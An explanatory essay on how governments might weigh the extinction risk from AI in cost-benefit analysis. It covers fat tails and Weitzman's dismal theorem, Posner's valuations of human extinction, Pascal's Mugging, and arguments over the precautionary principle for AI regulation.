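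Readers can also infer very little about an official's risk estimate from her decision. An official who approves the AI testing rule must think it reduces risk by at least 1 in 200,000 a year, its break-even value, but her estimate could be 1 in 150,000 or 1 in 1,000. An assessment can publish the break-even value, but presenting it as an estimate of the actual reduction would be circular, because the official would be defending her decision with a number taken from that decision.

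The philosopher Jon Elster doubts that such numbers are worth having. He writes that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer. Phillips-Robins replies that officials should respond to poor estimates by making better ones. That is easier for near events, because forecasters soon find out whether they were right. The essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* accepts forecasts of one year and perhaps five, but considers longer ones almost useless for policy. It also suggests starting any estimate of extinction from zero, since humans have never died out. That record is weak evidence of low risk, because no species could look back on its own extinction.

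One objection, from an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, is that regulators have dealt with risks before without exact numbers, and that only the most radical libertarian would wait for such numbers before regulating. This is a good argument for allowing regulation under uncertainty, but it doesn't provide a figure to use in the assessment.

### Why the expected loss can grow without limit

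Even if the analyst has probabilities, extreme events may be far more common than a bell curve implies. Share prices show this pattern, which is called a fat tail. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, was 50.3%. Phillips-Robins calculates that the largest rise would have been about 16% if monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread.

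In climate economics, Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how a fat tail could make the standard calculation fail. He called the result the dismal theorem. It has three main steps:

1. An analyst describes the future growth of consumption with a bell curve but doesn't know how wide the curve is. She has to estimate the width from limited data, so she averages over many possible curves, some of them very wide. The average has a fatter tail than any one bell curve.
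2. With risk aversion of 2, the value Weitzman uses, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much when it has fallen to a hundredth.
3. The analyst multiplies the value of the extra dollar in each possible future by the probability of that future, and adds up the results.

The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show what goes wrong in the third step. Both distributions start with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

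| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Probability, fat tail | Value × probability, fat tail | Value × probability, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1/10,000 | 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 98 | Practically zero |
| 1/100,000,000 | 10 quadrillion | 1 in 33 million | 305 million | Practically zero |

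An analyst using the bell curve can stop after a row or two and miss almost none of the total. With the fat tail, each worse future adds more to the total than the last, so the total has no limit. Taken literally, this means society should give up nearly everything it produces to avoid the worst futures. More data makes the tail thinner, but Weitzman proved that the total is still infinite after any finite number of observations.

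In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, another climate economist, argues that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. The tail must be fat, and losing the last bit of consumption must be infinitely bad. On the second assumption, he writes, a government should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. He also looked at past collapses in consumption and found that their tail did not seem fat enough to produce the infinite result. That check can't settle the question for extinction, because every collapse in the record left survivors.

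Nordhaus also noticed that the theorem doesn't model policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would do the same damage under every policy and would not affect the choice between policies. Likewise, a disaster that testing can't prevent adds nothing to the benefits of an AI testing rule, however terrible the disaster is.

He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's model already limited the loss by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derived this minimum from the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level. But Weitzman thought the value for a whole civilisation might be far higher. A value of 1,000 times yearly consumption would lower the minimum to 0.1% and raise the most that an extra dollar can be worth from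 about $10,000 to about $1 million.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered an earlier version of these objections. He agreed that economists could easily remove the infinity, but said the result would then depend on obscure details of how they removed it. The invented table has the same problem. The largest entry in its fat-tail column is 0.3 if the analyst stops at a hundredth of today's consumption, and 98 if she stops at a ten-thousandth. Weitzman wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis, but he wanted economists to publish results for many different assumptions about extreme losses and to tell politicians plainly when the results conflicted.

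Most regulations avoid this difficulty because the harms they address, such as injuries from unsafe factory presses, can't ruin a whole country. An AI assessment also avoids it if the assessor fixes the severity in advance, as with the hypothetical disaster that kills one million people. The difficulty arises when the assessor adds up disasters of every size, up to and including extinction.

### What would extinction cost?

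Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion, or $100,000 for each of the roughly six billion people alive at the time. The estimate appears in *Catastrophe*, his book about dangers that could end civilisation or all human life, as Parson explains in *The Big One* (2007).

Studies of American workers had put the value of a statistical life at about $7 million. Multiplying that by six billion people gives $42 quadrillion, 70 times Posner's minimum. The Harvard Crimson reports two reasons why he did not use this calculation. Workers in poor countries accept more danger for a given rise in pay, so the same method would put a much lower value on their lives. People also seem to value their lives less as the risk of death becomes more remote.

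In a talk that Reason magazine covered, Posner put the cost of a biological attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each death and adding $300 trillion for pain and suffering. That is more than the $600 trillion he gave as a minimum for the death of everyone on Earth. Both figures can be right because the lower one is only a minimum, but an assessor who used it as her main estimate would be treating extinction as the smaller loss. In a hostile review in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, the reviewer considers the $600 trillion absurd for a different reason, arguing that nobody can put such losses into dollars at all.

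The objection to multiplying is strongest when the risk to each person is large. People can't pay more than they own, so what they would pay to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk is a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid a 1 in 2 risk. But a rule that lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 200,000 lowers each person's risk by only that much, and the value of a statistical life is meant for changes that small. Multiplication is therefore a reasonable way to value the deaths of people now alive, but it leaves out whatever else would be lost if nobody survived. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) makes a similar distinction between ordinary economic shocks, after which output rebounds and people rebuild, and extinction, after which nobody could rebuild.

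The largest omission is people not yet born. A much higher estimate by Posner, $336 quadrillion, uses Earth's future population, according to an article on the website Afflictor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that it still ignores unborn generations. If 130 million people were born every year, and the assessor valued each at the $100,000 implied by Posner's minimum, each future year would add $13 trillion.

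| How the assessor counts future births | Amount added to the $600 trillion |
|---|---|
| Discounted at 7% a year | $186 trillion |
| Discounted at 3% a year | $433 trillion |
| Discounted at 1% a year | $1,300 trillion |
| No discounting, for 10,000 years | $130,000 trillion |

At the usual official discount rates, counting future generations less than doubles the estimated loss from extinction. Without discounting, counting them makes the estimate more than 200 times larger, and the assessor could raise it further just by assuming that humanity will last longer.

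Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base policy on these larger figures. They argue that the case for protecting future generations goes too far, because it also implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to make extinction slightly less likely. They believe democratic governments can't adopt a policy with that implication.

### When a tiny probability decides everything

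Once the loss is large enough, even a very small chance of preventing it can outweigh a benefit that is almost certain. Suppose an official can fund either a pollution programme that will probably save 5,000 lives or research with a tiny chance of preventing extinction. The pollution programme is worth $50 billion at $10 million per life. If extinction costs $600 trillion, the research is worth more if its chance of success is above 1 in 12,000. If extinction costs $336 quadrillion, a chance of 1 in 6.7 million is enough. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's Mugging, in which someone can win any argument by claiming that the stakes are high enough.

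This reasoning is hard to reject without also rejecting something that seems obviously right. A 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than saving one life for certain. Another tiny cut in the chance of success also seems acceptable if it greatly increases the number of lives saved. After a million such cuts, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and further cuts can make it arbitrarily small. An official who rejects the last option has to say which step was a bad trade.

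Phillips-Robins gives a Bayesian reply, which combines a new claim with what the official already knows about similar programmes. Suppose that past programmes saved no lives on average, with some doing good and others harm, and that their results typically varied by about 100 lives. Suppose also that the likely error in a new claim is as large as the claim itself. If both follow bell curves, the official should expect:

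**lives saved = claim × 100² ÷ (100² + claim²)**

| Lives that supporters claim a programme will save | Lives the official should expect it to save |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 0.01 |

Beyond a certain point, a larger claimed benefit makes a programme less attractive. This fits common sense, because a claim that one local programme will save a million lives is probably wrong.

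But the reply depends on past results following a bell curve. If a few past programmes had saved enormous numbers of people, as one might expect for pandemics, whose death tolls have a fat tail, the official would have less reason to dismiss a large claim. The reply also works best when someone has made up the stakes, as a mugger does by promising to save any number of lives. Campaigners for AI safety did not invent the size of the world's population. For an AI rule, the doubtful part is the claimed risk reduction, so an official should discount that number.

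Not every small probability raises this problem. The nuclear regulators based their accident rate of 1 in 50,000 a year on component records and plant studies. An official has much more reason to distrust a probability of 1 in a billion based only on someone's judgement.

### Can officials decide without a probability?

Maxmin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, requires no probabilities, but it can't help with the AI testing rule, since extinction remains possible with or without testing. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argue that when probabilities are missing, it is equally rational to choose the option with the best possible outcome. An official who did that might want to develop AI as fast as possible, in the hope that it would cure every disease.

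The precautionary principle is often less strict. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a statement of environmental principles, countries facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone "cost-effective measures" because they lack full scientific certainty. The declaration doesn't specify how much they should spend. Some supporters would apply the principle only to threats above a minimum level of plausibility. Phillips-Robins replies that officials need probabilities to set that level, and could then use the same probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis.

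The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle because they can forbid every option. Suppose a rule lowers the yearly chance of extinction from AI by 1 in a million but, by delaying new medicines, raises the yearly chance from a pandemic by 1 in 2 million. The rule still makes extinction less likely overall, but an official can see that only by comparing the two numbers.

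Sunstein nevertheless makes an exception for potential catastrophes that nobody can assign a probability to. For these, he recommends a large margin of safety and the cheapest measures that achieve it. A bridge engineer who expects a load of 40 tonnes might build for 120. An AI regulator could similarly require safeguards well before a model reaches the level of ability experts consider dangerous. But someone would still have to decide how large the margin should be, and a cost-benefit analysis of that decision would need a probability.

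### The case against regulating, and a reply

The law professor John McGinnis opposes regulating AI for existential risk, even as a precaution. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that the danger is neither imminent nor probable, and that regulators could not tell which research was dangerous, so they would hold back useful work. National rules might also give rogue states an advantage, and he thinks an international ban would be difficult or impossible to verify. He would rather subsidise safe AI development, which would also teach people more about the dangers.

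McGinnis's worry about rogue states is serious for any assessor, but the claim that regulators can't tell where the danger lies has become less convincing. By 2024 the US Commerce Department could list the dangerous abilities it wanted developers to report. McGinnis also needs the missing probability himself, because calling the danger improbable is already a rough estimate, and a government would need a better one to decide how much to spend on subsidies.

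*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) replies to McGinnis and other critics of precaution. It argues that international law already obliges countries to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and that scientific uncertainty does not justify waiting. It also argues that the Rio Declaration requires measures to be cost-effective, but does not require their benefits to exceed their costs. The paper points out that McGinnis relies on Sunstein's criticism of precaution, although Sunstein supports precaution against catastrophes whose probability is unknown.

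Sunstein does allow an exception to cost-benefit analysis, but it applies only when nobody can assign a probability. Anyone who agrees with Friedman and Phillips-Robins that every decision implies a probability would never use the exception. The legal argument for precaution is also open to dispute. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution was a general principle of international law.

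Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that their products are safe, though they accept that this version of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof this way in 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River. Druzin and colleagues want governments to keep AI products off the market until their possible harms are "fully understood". No test could establish that a model will never contribute to human extinction, so a regulator who applied that standard literally could not approve any advanced model, including one that might help prevent a pandemic.
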